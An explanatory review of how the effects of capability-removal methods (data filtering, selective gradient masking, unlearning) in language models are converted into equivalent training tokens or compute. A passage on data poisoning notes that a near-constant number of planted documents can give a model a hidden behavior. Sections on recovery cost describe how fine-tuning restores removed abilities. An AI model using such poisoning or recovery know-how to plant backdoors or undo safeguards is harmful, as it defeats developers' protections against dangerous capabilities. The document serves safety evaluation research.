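# Expressing Safety Interventions in Equivalent Data or Compute

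## What it means to convert a safety effect into data or compute

AI developers can try to keep a language model from having an ability they consider dangerous, such as knowledge of how to culture a virus. They may leave the relevant text out of the training data, confine what the model learns from that text to parts they later delete, or retrain the finished model to remove the ability. Researchers who test these measures increasingly state the result as an amount of training data or computation. For example, a treated model might perform as well on virology questions as an ordinary model trained on a million words of virology, or as one trained with a hundredth of the computation.

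Such conversions exist because raw scores are hard to interpret. A language model reads text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. Its loss on a text is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, so a higher loss means worse prediction. If a safety measure raises the loss on virology papers by 0.4, how large an effect that is depends on the starting loss. A model that guesses blindly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8, and it gets well below that just by learning which tokens are common. At a loss of 3, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 5 percent. Reaching a loss of 2 means raising that to about 14 percent, which takes grammar, context and some knowledge of the subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud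 and colleagues, 2025) converts losses into compute for this reason, since getting from 10 to 9 takes far less compute than getting from 3 to 2.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) times the number of training tokens. One of the models in the Shilov study has 64 million parameters and trained on 1.2 billion tokens, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP of training compute.

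Loss falls as compute grows, along a curve regular enough to fit with a formula, called a scaling law. Because this regularity holds over many orders of magnitude, a researcher can use the curve to convert a loss into an amount of compute. Raw loss is a poor guide to effort because the curve's slope is gentle. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction to the field, calculates from an early set of measurements that doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only about 5 percent, and that halving the loss takes roughly ten thousand times as many parameters. The scaling law in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes a floor below which the loss does not fall, however much compute is used. Close to that floor, a small difference in loss can correspond to an enormous difference in compute.

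### The safety measures and how researchers test them

Experiments on removing abilities need two collections of test text. The forget set measures the ability developers want the model to lack, and the retain set measures the abilities they want it to keep. A broken model has high loss on both sets, so high loss on the forget set is weak evidence of successful removal unless loss on the retain set stays low.

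Models of the size that most researchers can afford are too weak to show dangerous skills, so the experiments use stand-ins. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia and tracked the effect on related subjects such as chemistry and distant ones such as history. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) used virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, which are closer to the real concern, and the programming language Lisp as a substitute for a private codebase.

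Data filtering removes unwanted text before training starts. Rathi and Radford use a small classifier to mark medical text, then remove either whole documents or only the marked tokens inside them. The model still trains on any medical text the classifier misses.

Shilov and colleagues propose selective gradient masking (SGTM), which leaves the unwanted text in the training data. Training computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust each weight. For text labeled as unwanted, SGTM cancels the adjustments to all but a small reserved set of weights, which the developers set to zero at the end of training. Roland and colleagues built a related method that gives the model a removable module for each sensitive subject, so one training run yields several models with different abilities.

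Unlearning trains a finished model further so that it loses an ability. The usual baseline is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which pushes the model's internal activity on text related to that ability toward a random direction while keeping its activity on other text unchanged.

Whether someone can reverse these measures matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An outsider can fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on a modest amount of new text, and the developer cannot intervene.

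### The shared recipe

All of the conversions follow the same procedure. A researcher starts with a baseline model trained without the safety measure, varies one input (the amount of forget text, the total compute or the amount of fine-tuning), and plots the model's score on a test against that input. The researcher then finds where the curve reaches the score of the model with the safety measure and reads off the input at that point.

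In a hypothetical example, a team trains four baseline models with increasing compute and measures each one's loss on the forget set.

| Baseline's training compute (arbitrary units) | Forget loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 |

The treated model, trained with 1,000 units, ends with a forget loss of 3.0, which is 0.4 higher than the baseline's 2.6. The baseline needed only 100 units to reach 3.0, so the treated model used ten times as much compute to reach the same loss on this test. If the treated model's loss had been 3.2, which falls between two rows, the team would interpolate on logarithmic axes and estimate that the baseline needed about 30 units.

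On another subject, each tenfold increase in compute might lower the baseline's loss by only 0.2. A 0.4 rise in loss would then correspond to two tenfold reductions in compute, so the treated model would perform like a baseline trained with 10 units. The same rise that was a tenfold setback on the previous subject would be a hundredfold setback on this one.

### Three units

When the input is forget text, the procedure gives the equivalent exposure, which is the number of forget tokens that would give a normally trained model the same forget loss. This number measures how much the model learned about the subject. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories, aiming to remove the Spanish, and deliberately left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. Its forget loss matched that of a normally trained model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. They divide the equivalent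 exposure by the number of unlabeled tokens and call the result leakage.

When the input is training compute, the conversion gives effective compute, which is the compute a baseline would need to match the treated model's observed performance. Comparing it with the compute actually used shows how far behind the treated model is, and papers report this comparison in different forms. Rathi and Radford divide actual compute by effective compute and report a compute slowdown, such as 100×. Shilov and colleagues report a compute penalty, which is one minus the ratio of effective to actual compute, so a 100× slowdown is a 99 percent penalty. Roland and colleagues report the ratio itself, here 0.01, and call it the compute ratio.

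Slowdowns and percentage penalties are interchangeable, but which is easier to read depends on the size of the effect. Slowdowns of 100× and 1,000× are plainly far apart, while the equivalent penalties of 99 and 99.9 percent look almost the same. For slight damage to the retain set, the percentage is easier to read, since a 5 percent penalty is a slowdown of only 1.05×.

When the input is fine-tuning, the procedure gives the recovery cost, which is the number of steps, tokens or amount of compute needed to restore a removed ability to a stated level. It measures how hard the change is to reverse, so it is a gauge of tamper resistance, the ability of a safeguard to survive changes to the model's weights. Here the curve tracks the treated model as the researcher fine-tunes it on forget text, and the baseline sets the level to reach. Shilov and colleagues and Rathi and Radford both count how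 much fine-tuning a treated model needs to match the forget loss of a model with no safety measure. Roland and colleagues instead fine-tune every model on the same small sample, about half a million tokens per subject, and convert the resulting loss into a compute ratio.

A model can look very different when measured in equivalent data or compute rather than in loss. Rathi and Radford's unlearned model started with a much higher loss on medical text than their filtered models did, yet it needed the least fine-tuning to catch up with the baseline. A high loss on such text can mean either that the knowledge is absent or that it is present but the model no longer uses it.

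### Where the units came from

Recovery cost derives from relearning time, which unlearning researchers were using by 2020 in experiments on small image classifiers. In *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020), researchers tried to erase 25 images from a classifier trained on 500. They then fine-tuned the scrubbed model on the complete data and counted the epochs, or passes through the data, until its loss on the erased images fell below the original model's. They used this count as a proxy for the information left in the weights. Ideally, it would match the count for a model that had never seen the 25 images, since any capable model can learn them eventually.

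A later survey, *Machine Unlearning* (2024), rates relearning time as easy to understand but weak as an evaluation. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) objects that versions timed in seconds give little insight into how relearning proceeds, and proposes a measure based on how it converges. The length of an epoch also depends on the size of the dataset, and the number of seconds depends on the hardware. Counting tokens or compute avoids at least these last two problems.

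*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) introduced a precursor to the data unit while measuring how much training on English helps a model learn the programming language Python. Its measure, the effective data transferred, is the amount of additional Python data that a model of the same size, trained from scratch, would need to match the loss of a model trained on English and then fine-tuned on Python. For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, this was about a thousand times the fine-tuning data. The amount was negative for small models with plentiful Python data, which did worse after training on English than without it.

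The concept of effective compute comes from research on algorithmic progress, which tries to separate improvements in training methods from growth in computing power. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) held performance constant and compared the compute needed to reach it. The paper raised the same objection to accuracy that Shilov and colleagues later raised to loss. A five-point gain in accuracy removes fewer than half of a model's errors if it starts at 89 percent, but nearly all of them if it starts at 94.99 percent.

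Hernandez and Brown calculated that matching AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern interest in neural networks, took 44 times fewer operations in 2019 than in 2012. They then combined such efficiency gains with the growth in raw compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and methods became about 25 times more efficient, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. This figure, which they considered speculative, is how much the methods of 2012 would have had to be scaled up to get the results of 2018. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) later estimated that better algorithms double effective compute about every nine months.

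Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, applied the idea to improvements made after training, such as giving a model a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. They measure the performance of a model trained with compute C when it has the enhancement, then estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to perform as well. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ divided by C, and it was above 5 for most of the enhancements they surveyed. A compute slowdown is the reciprocal of this ratio, because a model that has lost an ability performs as though it had been trained with less compute.

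### Four choices behind every figure

Every conversion depends on the baseline, the test, the range of measurement and what the experimenter holds fixed. Two careful teams can choose these differently and get different numbers for the same safety intervention.

The filtering and masking studies differ in how they build the baseline curve. Rathi and Radford estimate compute from a series of separate unfiltered models, each trained on the amount of data that suits its size. Shilov and colleagues fit a curve to four models of this kind. Roland and colleagues use the learning curve of a single baseline run and match the treated model to a point partway through it. This takes less compute, but a model stopped partway through training differs from a smaller model trained to completion. Hernandez and Brown encountered this problem when they smoothed the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large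 the weight adjustments are at each stage of training. The change often raised their measured efficiency gains two- to fourfold while making no meaningful difference to final performance. The baseline's ability in the filtered subject also matters. Rathi and Radford trained on an educational selection of web pages because models trained on the ordinary selection did poorly on the relevant benchmarks, and a filter can remove little medical knowledge from a baseline that has hardly any.

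The choice of test can matter even more. Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain of InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained on human feedback, at more than 3,900 for following instructions, more than 130 on some other language tasks, and nothing on many others. Safety studies mostly convert loss, which is easy to measure and changes smoothly. But deleting part of a network can make it assign extremely low probabilities to the relevant words, which inflates the loss even if the knowledge remains. Shilov and colleagues correct for this in most of their experiments with a calibration step before measuring. Rathi and Radford add multiple-choice and free-response questions, partly because one of their filtering methods acts directly on the loss. They could use those questions only on their largest models, because the smaller baselines answered too poorly to show any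 effect, so their slowdown figures are based on loss alone.

The compute-equivalent gain usually depends on the range over which two curves are compared, because the curves are rarely parallel. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at one level of loss and 29 times at a lower one. Extrapolating the curves to the compute of 2017's notable models gave a figure of about 77 times. They therefore treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute rather than a single multiplier.

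The same caution applies to large safety effects. Shilov and colleagues report a 99 percent compute penalty on biology for SGTM, which means the model's effective compute was about 1 percent of the compute it used. The smallest of their four baseline models used roughly 2 percent of that compute, so the 99 percent figure relies on extrapolating the fitted curve below any model they trained. It is better evidence that the penalty is very large than that it is 99 percent rather than 98.

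Experimenters hold different things fixed depending on the unit. To measure equivalent exposure, Shilov and colleagues keep the retain text constant and add forget tokens, so that the models differ in their knowledge of the subject and as little as possible in general ability. In their compute comparison, they hold the total budget constant. The compute saved by filtering then goes to other text, and the filtered model can outperform the baseline on the retain set, which gives a negative penalty. In a fine-tuning test, the text and the learning rate both affect how much training recovery takes. Shilov and colleagues fine-tune on equal parts forget and retain text, whereas Rathi and Radford fine-tune on medical text and search, for each model, for the learning rate that restores the ability in the fewest steps. A determined attacker would make the same search, and without it a safeguard can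 look robust only because the attack was badly tuned.

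## Exposure experiments: how many training tokens an effect is worth

Equivalent exposure measures how much a model learns about an unwanted subject from text that the labels missed. To keep a subject out of a model, developers must first find the text that teaches it, and the classifiers they can afford to run on a whole training set make mistakes. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98 percent of the target text, but more than half of what it flagged was something else. A looser filter would discard less of the useful text but let more of the target text into training.

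### How selective gradient masking works

A typical language model is a stack of blocks. Each block has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a layer of hidden units, which process each position separately. Before training, SGTM reserves a few heads and hidden units in every block for the forget set. In the model trained on English and Spanish stories, it reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units. The remaining weights are the retain weights.

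When the model trains on text labeled as forget, it makes its predictions with all of its weights, but the training program cancels the updates to the retain weights, so only the reserved weights change. On text labeled as retain, the program switches the reserved weights off while the model makes its predictions. The reserved weights receive no update, and the retain weights learn to predict without them. Training on text that the classifier could not label confidently updates all the weights. This unlabeled text includes any forget text the classifier missed. After training, the developers permanently set the reserved weights to zero.

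These rules allow unlabeled Spanish to change the retain weights, but it mostly doesn't, because of an effect that Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) call absorption in *Gradient Routing*. Once part of a network specializes in something, related text mostly updates that part. SGTM builds on their method. In one experiment, they confined what a model learned from the token "California" to a single dimension of its internal state. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not confined.

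Shilov and colleagues looked for the same effect in SGTM by turning off the masking in a trained model and measuring the gradients from each language's text. Spanish text produced gradients mainly in the reserved weights, and English text mainly in the retain weights. The separation was much weaker in the retain weights, where the two languages produced gradients of similar size, so absorption may also depend on the direction of the gradients.

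### From a loss to a number of tokens

The stories come from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories in English totaling 466 million tokens. Shilov and colleagues had a language model translate them all into Spanish, which added 718 million tokens. With perfect labels, all of the Spanish was forget text, a quarter of the English was retain text, and the rest of the English was unlabeled. They then moved a chosen share of the Spanish into the unlabeled group to imitate a classifier that misses some of the Spanish.

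To build the baseline curve, they trained ordinary models on all of the English plus varying amounts of Spanish. Call the forget loss of an ordinary model that saw *n* Spanish tokens L(*n*). If an SGTM model ends with forget loss ℓ, and its unlabeled text contained *U* Spanish tokens, then its equivalent exposure is the number *n*\* for which

L(*n*\*) = ℓ,

and its leakage is *n*\*/*U*. Finding *n*\* exactly would take an impractical number of training runs, so they take the two ordinary models with the closest losses and interpolate linearly between them.

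In the earlier example, 144 million tokens, or 20 percent of the Spanish data, were unlabeled. Dividing the equivalent exposure of 965,000 tokens by 144 million gives a leakage of about 0.0067. Measured by loss, the SGTM model learned as much from 149 unlabeled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model learns from one.

Two details of the procedure inflate this figure. First, it is read from a straight line between two measured points. The first Spanish tokens lower the loss much faster than later ones, so the true curve lies below that line, and the line gives somewhat too many tokens. Second, the embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers, remain after the deletion. All of the text updated them in this experiment, because Spanish has many tokens that the English stories lack. Whatever they learned from labeled Spanish adds to *n*\*, although those tokens are not part of *U*.

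The lack of calibration has the opposite effect, because any artificial loss from the deletion makes the exposure look smaller than it is. Shilov and colleagues skipped calibration in this experiment to make models of different sizes easier to compare.

The amount of text in a token also varies. The Spanish stories took 54 percent more tokens than the same stories in English, because the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) was designed mainly around English. Leakage is a ratio of Spanish tokens to Spanish tokens, so the difference largely cancels out. But an exposure measured as 965,000 tokens would have a different count with another tokenizer.

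### The trend with model size

Shilov and colleagues repeated the measurement on models with 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters. Larger models leaked less at every share of unlabeled Spanish, even though the reserved part stayed at 64 hidden units per layer, which was 12.5 percent of each layer in the smallest model and about 3 percent in the largest. In the largest model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40 percent of the Spanish was unlabeled.

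A larger model can have lower leakage without being worse at Spanish. The researchers scaled the data along with the model, and the largest model trained for about eight times as many steps as the smallest. For the same share of missed text, *U* was therefore about eight times larger. If both models had ended with the same equivalent exposure, the larger one would have had about an eighth of the leakage. Exposure is what matters for safety, and it can stay the same or grow while leakage falls. At 40 percent unlabeled, for instance, a leakage of 0.02 would mean an exposure of 5.7 million tokens, six times that of the worked example.

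### Why data filtering always scores 1

Suppose a filter misses *U* tokens of Spanish. The filtered model then trains normally on all of the English and *U* tokens of Spanish, so it is one of the models on the baseline curve. Its equivalent exposure is *U* and its leakage is exactly 1. Leakage would be 1 whether the filter missed a thousand tokens or a hundred million, so it does not distinguish a good filter from a bad one. The difference between 0.0067 and 1 reflects only how each method handles the text that the labels missed.

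Comparing exposures is fairer to filtering. To leave a model with only 965,000 tokens of Spanish, a filter could miss at most about 0.13 percent of the 718 million. SGTM with labels that catch 80 percent of the Spanish therefore matches, on this loss, a filter that catches about 99.87 percent. This advantage is large if the labels are poor but disappears if they are nearly perfect, since SGTM tries to approximate a perfect filter and also weakens some of the model's other abilities.

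Roland and colleagues made a similar comparison in units of compute, where filtering has no fixed score. When they removed the labels from half of their training data, the filtered model matched the forget loss that the baseline had after 85 percent of its training, and their modular model matched the baseline's loss after 60 percent. The ranking agrees with that of Shilov and colleagues, but the gap is far smaller than 150 to 1. Much of the difference comes from the starting point. A compute ratio reflects everything that lowers a model's loss on virology papers, including its general command of English. Equivalent exposure measures only what the forget text adds, because it starts from ordinary models that have already trained on all of the retain text.

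The score of 1 also assumes that the missed text is typical of the forget set. It was in the stories experiment, where the researchers introduced the labeling errors artificially. A real classifier tends to miss text that looks unlike the rest of the forget set, such as a page of laboratory technique in the middle of a memoir. Those tokens might teach a model more or less than the average forget token, so the filtered model's measured exposure could differ from the number of tokens missed.

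### The older unit: effective data transferred

The first unit of this kind for language models was the effective data transferred, which Hernandez and colleagues used to express how much Python a model's training on English was worth. They found that a simple formula describes it when Python data is scarce:

D_T = *k* · D_F^α · N^β

Here D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning (both in characters) and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from English to Python, *k* is about 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. For the earlier example of 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives about 140 million characters, or 475 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues read a multiple of 1,000 off their curves, so the fit can be off by about a factor of two at a single point even though it looks clean across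 several orders of magnitude.

Since β is about twice α, making the model ten times larger increases transferred data about as much as having a hundred times more Python. The multiple shrinks by a factor of about 6.6 for every tenfold increase in real Python. The researchers fitted the formula only where the Python data was at most a tenth of what a model needs to get within 1 percent of its best possible loss. They tested only Python as a target, so it is unclear whether other pairs of subjects follow the same law.

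*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposes a different formula, fitted to a model with 2.8 billion parameters:

L = (A · *p*^−α + G) · *f*^−β + E

In this version, *p* is the amount of pretraining, *f* is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is the loss that no amount of training removes. The new term, G, is the transfer gap. It remains however large *p* becomes, and only text on the target subject can reduce the loss further. If G is large, general training can never substitute for much of the forget text, so removing that text is effective. If G is close to zero, a model could achieve most of the same reduction in loss from the rest of its training data.

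The two data units differ in their baselines. Hernandez and colleagues compare against models trained only on Python, so anything useful a model learned from English counts as extra Python. Under Shilov and colleagues' baseline, a perfectly filtered English model has zero Spanish exposure. If they had instead compared against models trained only on Spanish, it would probably have had some, because knowing how stories go helps in any language.

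### Whether one token is worth as much as another

Both units treat text as a uniform substance, like flour. Research on repeated data shows how far this holds. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out what happens when developers run out of new text and reuse the old. Up to four passes through the data were nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens. They describe the decline in value after that with a formula for effective data,

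D′ = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*)),

where U is now the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass and R\* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes through a million tokens are then worth 3.7 million fresh ones, and sixteen passes about 10.5 million. No number of passes is worth more than 16 million.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens directly, using the same conversion as Hernandez and colleagues. For each run with repeated data, they found the amount of fresh text that gives the same loss and divided the gain by the number of repeated tokens. In models of 23 to 361 million parameters, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about four or five passes in models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter,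 and after about ten passes in models with 300.

Some of their results do not fit any formula for effective data. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare ended with a higher loss than a single pass through the same text, so the repetitions had negative value as data. The loss also depended on the order of the text. With the same tokens repeated the same number of times, showing each portion several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repetitions out. A token count cannot reflect this difference, because it was the same in both cases.

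Shilov and colleagues made a single pass through their stories, so repetition does not distort their figure. Repetition would matter for a real subject, where the forget text may be scarce and the same protocol may appear on dozens of websites. Anyone reporting an exposure of a million tokens would then also need to state how many were unique.

Tokens that a model reads only once are also unequal. According to *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), models learn frequent tokens early and rare ones much later, even when the overall loss falls smoothly. The first million tokens of Spanish would therefore teach mostly common words. An SGTM model with the same average loss might retain some rare words and lose some common ones.

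*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimates how much individual training sequences contribute to a model's outputs. Its searches covered more than 5 million sequences, and for most outputs a small number of them accounted for a large part of the total influence. These estimates are for whole sequences, but Rathi and Radford's filtering results point to a similar pattern within documents. Removing only the marked tokens gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retaining than removing whole documents, which suggests that much of the text in a medical document contributes little medical knowledge. If the relevant knowledge is concentrated in a few passages, an average over all forget tokens is a poor measure of whether the model learned from those passages.

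### Whether the count or the share matters

Developers often describe a filter by the percentage of harmful text that it misses, whereas equivalent exposure is an absolute number. Evidence for using an absolute number comes from research on data poisoning, in which someone plants documents in the training data to give a model a hidden behavior. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of documents needed hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. In further experiments they varied the share of planted documents separately, and success again depended mainly on how many the model had been trained on.

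If ordinary forget text works the same way, filters have to improve as models grow. A filter that misses a fixed 1 percent lets through 20 times as much text when the training set is 20 times larger. To keep exposure constant, the miss rate would have to fall to 0.05 percent. Shilov and colleagues cite the poisoning result for this reason, and contrast it with their own finding that leakage falls with size.

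There is also a clear case where the share matters. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters memorized almost nothing when the biographies made up 25 percent of the mixture or less, and it began to improve steadily only above 30 percent. At a 20 percent share, it still recalled almost none of the biographies after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Larger models started to memorize at smaller shares.

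Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model lowers its total loss most by using its capacity on web text, until the biographies are common enough that learning them lowers the loss more. This may also reconcile their result with that of Souly and colleagues, because a single planted behavior takes up very little capacity compared with hundreds of thousands of biographies. A dangerous subject could resemble either, depending on how much there is to learn.

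Gu and colleagues found thresholds of this kind in the loss as well as in recall. Below such a threshold on the baseline curve, adding forget text would hardly change the loss, so very different amounts of text would correspond to almost the same loss and the conversion would be unreliable. The leakage experiment can't show whether count or share matters for Spanish, because adding Spanish to a fixed amount of English raises both.

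Gu and colleagues also found that models memorized more people in total when the researchers discarded a random part of the biographies and showed the rest more often. Chai and Xiong had found that a repeated token is usually worth less than a fresh one, but they measured loss on new text. For recalling specific facts, a repeated token can be worth more. The exchange rate between repeated and fresh tokens therefore depends on the test, and recall is the more relevant test for some dangerous knowledge, such as an exact recipe.

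### Small models and an easy subject

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage only in the stories experiment, so the largest model with a leakage figure has 64 million parameters. Related methods work in much larger models, but the studies report other measures instead of leakage. Roland and colleagues trained models with up to 5 billion parameters and reported compute ratios. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, applied gradient masking to finished models with up to 35 billion parameters and reported benchmark scores. These results make it more plausible that masking works at scale, but they don't show how much leakage there would be.

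Even if an exposure figure is correct, the same exposure might affect a large model differently. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models could learn a dangerous ability from the few samples a filter misses. A tiny model learns only poor Spanish from an exposure of 965,000 tokens, but a frontier model might learn much more.

Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English because it has its own vocabulary and grammar. It made up about 60 percent of the training tokens, so the reserved weights had plenty of labeled examples to specialize on. Virology shares nearly all of its words with the rest of biology and would be a tiny part of any real training set. Biology was only 3.7 percent of the tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, but Shilov and colleagues converted that result into compute.

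The leakage figures are based only on loss on Spanish children's stories. The experiments didn't test whether the models could answer a question in Spanish or translate a sentence. Loss may be an even weaker guide for technical subjects. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models get better at predicting specialist papers mostly through general language skills, and that subject knowledge accounts for a larger share of the improvement only as models grow. A small model's loss on virology papers could therefore be much the same whether or not it had learned any virology.

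## Scaling-curve experiments: how much compute a removed ability is worth

Converting a loss into training compute requires a formula for how the baseline's loss falls as compute grows. In their Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues used a simple power law,

ℓ = α · C^−β

where ℓ is the loss, C is the training compute in FLOP, and α and β are constants that they fitted to ordinary models of several sizes. They fitted a separate curve for each group of subjects, because loss on biology articles can fall at a different rate from loss on history articles.

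### The inversion formula

Solving the formula for C gives the compute at which the baseline reaches any given loss. If a treated model has loss ℓ, its effective compute is

C_eff = (α/ℓ)^(1/β)

Now suppose that the treated model used compute C, and that a baseline with the same compute has loss ℓ_b. The same formula gives C = (α/ℓ_b)^(1/β). Dividing actual by effective compute gives the slowdown:

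S = C / C_eff = (ℓ/ℓ_b)^(1/β)

The constant α cancels out, so the slowdown depends only on β and on how many times higher the treated model's loss is. The compute penalty is 1 − 1/S.

β tends to be small for language models, so the exponent 1/β is large and magnifies small differences in loss. If β is 0.05, a 5 percent increase in loss corresponds to a factor of 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, in compute. If β is 0.10, the same increase corresponds to a factor of only about 1.6.

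| Increase in loss | Slowdown if β = 0.05 | Slowdown if β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 5% | 2.7× | 1.6× |
| 20% | 38× | 6.2× |
| 50% | 3,300× | 58× |

An error in β matters more for large slowdowns. If the true exponent is within 10 percent of the fitted one, a calculated slowdown of 20× could really be anywhere from 15× to 28×, and one of 7,000× could be anywhere from about 3,100× to 19,000×.

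By the same arithmetic, penalties of 95, 96 and 99 percent correspond to slowdowns of 20×, 25× and 100×. Rounding matters near 100 percent, since a penalty that rounds to 99 percent could correspond to a slowdown anywhere from 67× to 200×.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set. Wikipedia's classification service scores each article on 64 topics, and they labeled each article with its highest-scoring topic. An article about a drug or a wetland may have a different label but still contain plenty of biology, so the labels miss some of the target text even without artificial errors.

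The experiments compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. SGTM reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each block. All models trained for the same number of steps.

The baseline curve came from ordinary models with 34, 64, 125 and 254 million parameters. These models were compute-optimal, meaning that training text grew in proportion to parameter count, which gives roughly the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Compute therefore grew with the square of model size. The biology penalties were 95 percent for the weak filter, 96 percent for the strict filter and 99 percent for SGTM.

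These penalties can also be expressed as model sizes. The two filtered models predicted biology articles about as well as ordinary models with 57 and 51 million parameters, and the SGTM model about as well as one with 25 million. The filters' penalties therefore lie inside the measured range, while SGTM's lies outside it. Removing the biology articles, less than 4 percent of the text, caused a 20× slowdown, and removing three more subjects raised it only to 25×.

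A model can also get a high forget slowdown by learning less about everything. When Shilov and colleagues tried the original masking method of Cloud and colleagues, the model's final losses on both general knowledge and biology were about the same as those of the weak filter's model a fifth of the way through training. Its biology slowdown would be larger than the weak filter's, although the masking method was no more selective.

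Developers could also keep a copy of the SGTM model with its reserved weights intact and offer it to trusted users. In the standard setup this copy was poor at biology, with an 85 percent penalty, because most of its weights never learned from the labeled biology text. Looser masking cut that penalty to 30 percent, but it also lowered the penalty after deletion from 99 to 88 percent, which reduces the slowdown from 100× to about 8×. Data filtering's penalty was 95 percent, a slowdown of about 20×, though Shilov and colleagues describe 88 percent as only modestly lower.

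### Removing medicine at six model sizes

Rathi and Radford measured how the slowdown changes as models grow. They trained compute-optimal models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and repeated the series with document filtering and two kinds of token filtering, loss masking and token removal. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens in the context but does not train the model to predict them. Token removal replaces them with a placeholder, so they are absent from the context too.

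To label individual tokens, they started with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognizable meaning. They chose 600 features related to medicine and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, then extended the label to neighboring tokens with weaker activation. Finally, they trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to label the whole training set.

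Medical language was widely scattered, and only about 23 percent of the documents contained no medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18 percent of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Document filtering therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical phrases in the documents it keeps.

At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30×, and token removal caused a slowdown of more than 7,000×. Expressed as penalties, these would be 97 and 99.99 percent. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, because loss on medical text fell more slowly with compute in the filtered models than in the baseline.

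The choice of test text probably makes these figures larger. Rathi and Radford measured loss on medical research articles after removing the tokens unrelated to medicine, so ordinary words, which a filtered model can predict well, do not reduce the measured difference.

### How much of the 7,000× is extrapolated

Rathi and Radford join the baseline results with straight lines on logarithmic axes and read off the compute at which a baseline would match the filtered model's loss. This measures the slowdown only if at least one baseline has a loss as high as the filtered model's. Going from 1.8 billion parameters down to 61 million reduces compute by a factor of about 890. Measuring a slowdown of 7,000× would require a baseline with about 22 million parameters.

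They do not describe a baseline of that size. Their list of models includes one with 13 million parameters, which would extend the range to about 19,500×, but they mention it only as part of a deliberately weak classifier. Going by their description, the 7,000× figure lies outside the measured range and comes from extending the line to about an eighth of the smallest baseline's compute.

The result holds whether or not the parameter count includes the embedding table, which accounts for roughly 45 million of the 61 million parameters in the smallest model. Some researchers leave the table out, which widens the range to about 2,800×, but that is still too small.

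The line may not stay straight that far down. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), a study of how performance improves when models make repeated attempts, suggests that loss may follow a power law only when training compute is large enough. If so, good predictions might require leaving out the smallest models. If the line bends, the true slowdown could be larger or smaller than 7,000×.

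It is safer to say that the slowdown exceeds 890×. If the extrapolation was necessary, the filtered model's loss must have been higher than every baseline's, so a model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text worse than an ordinary model a thirtieth of its size. The 30× figure for document filtering doesn't depend on extrapolation, because it corresponds to a baseline with about 330 million parameters, well within the range of baseline sizes.

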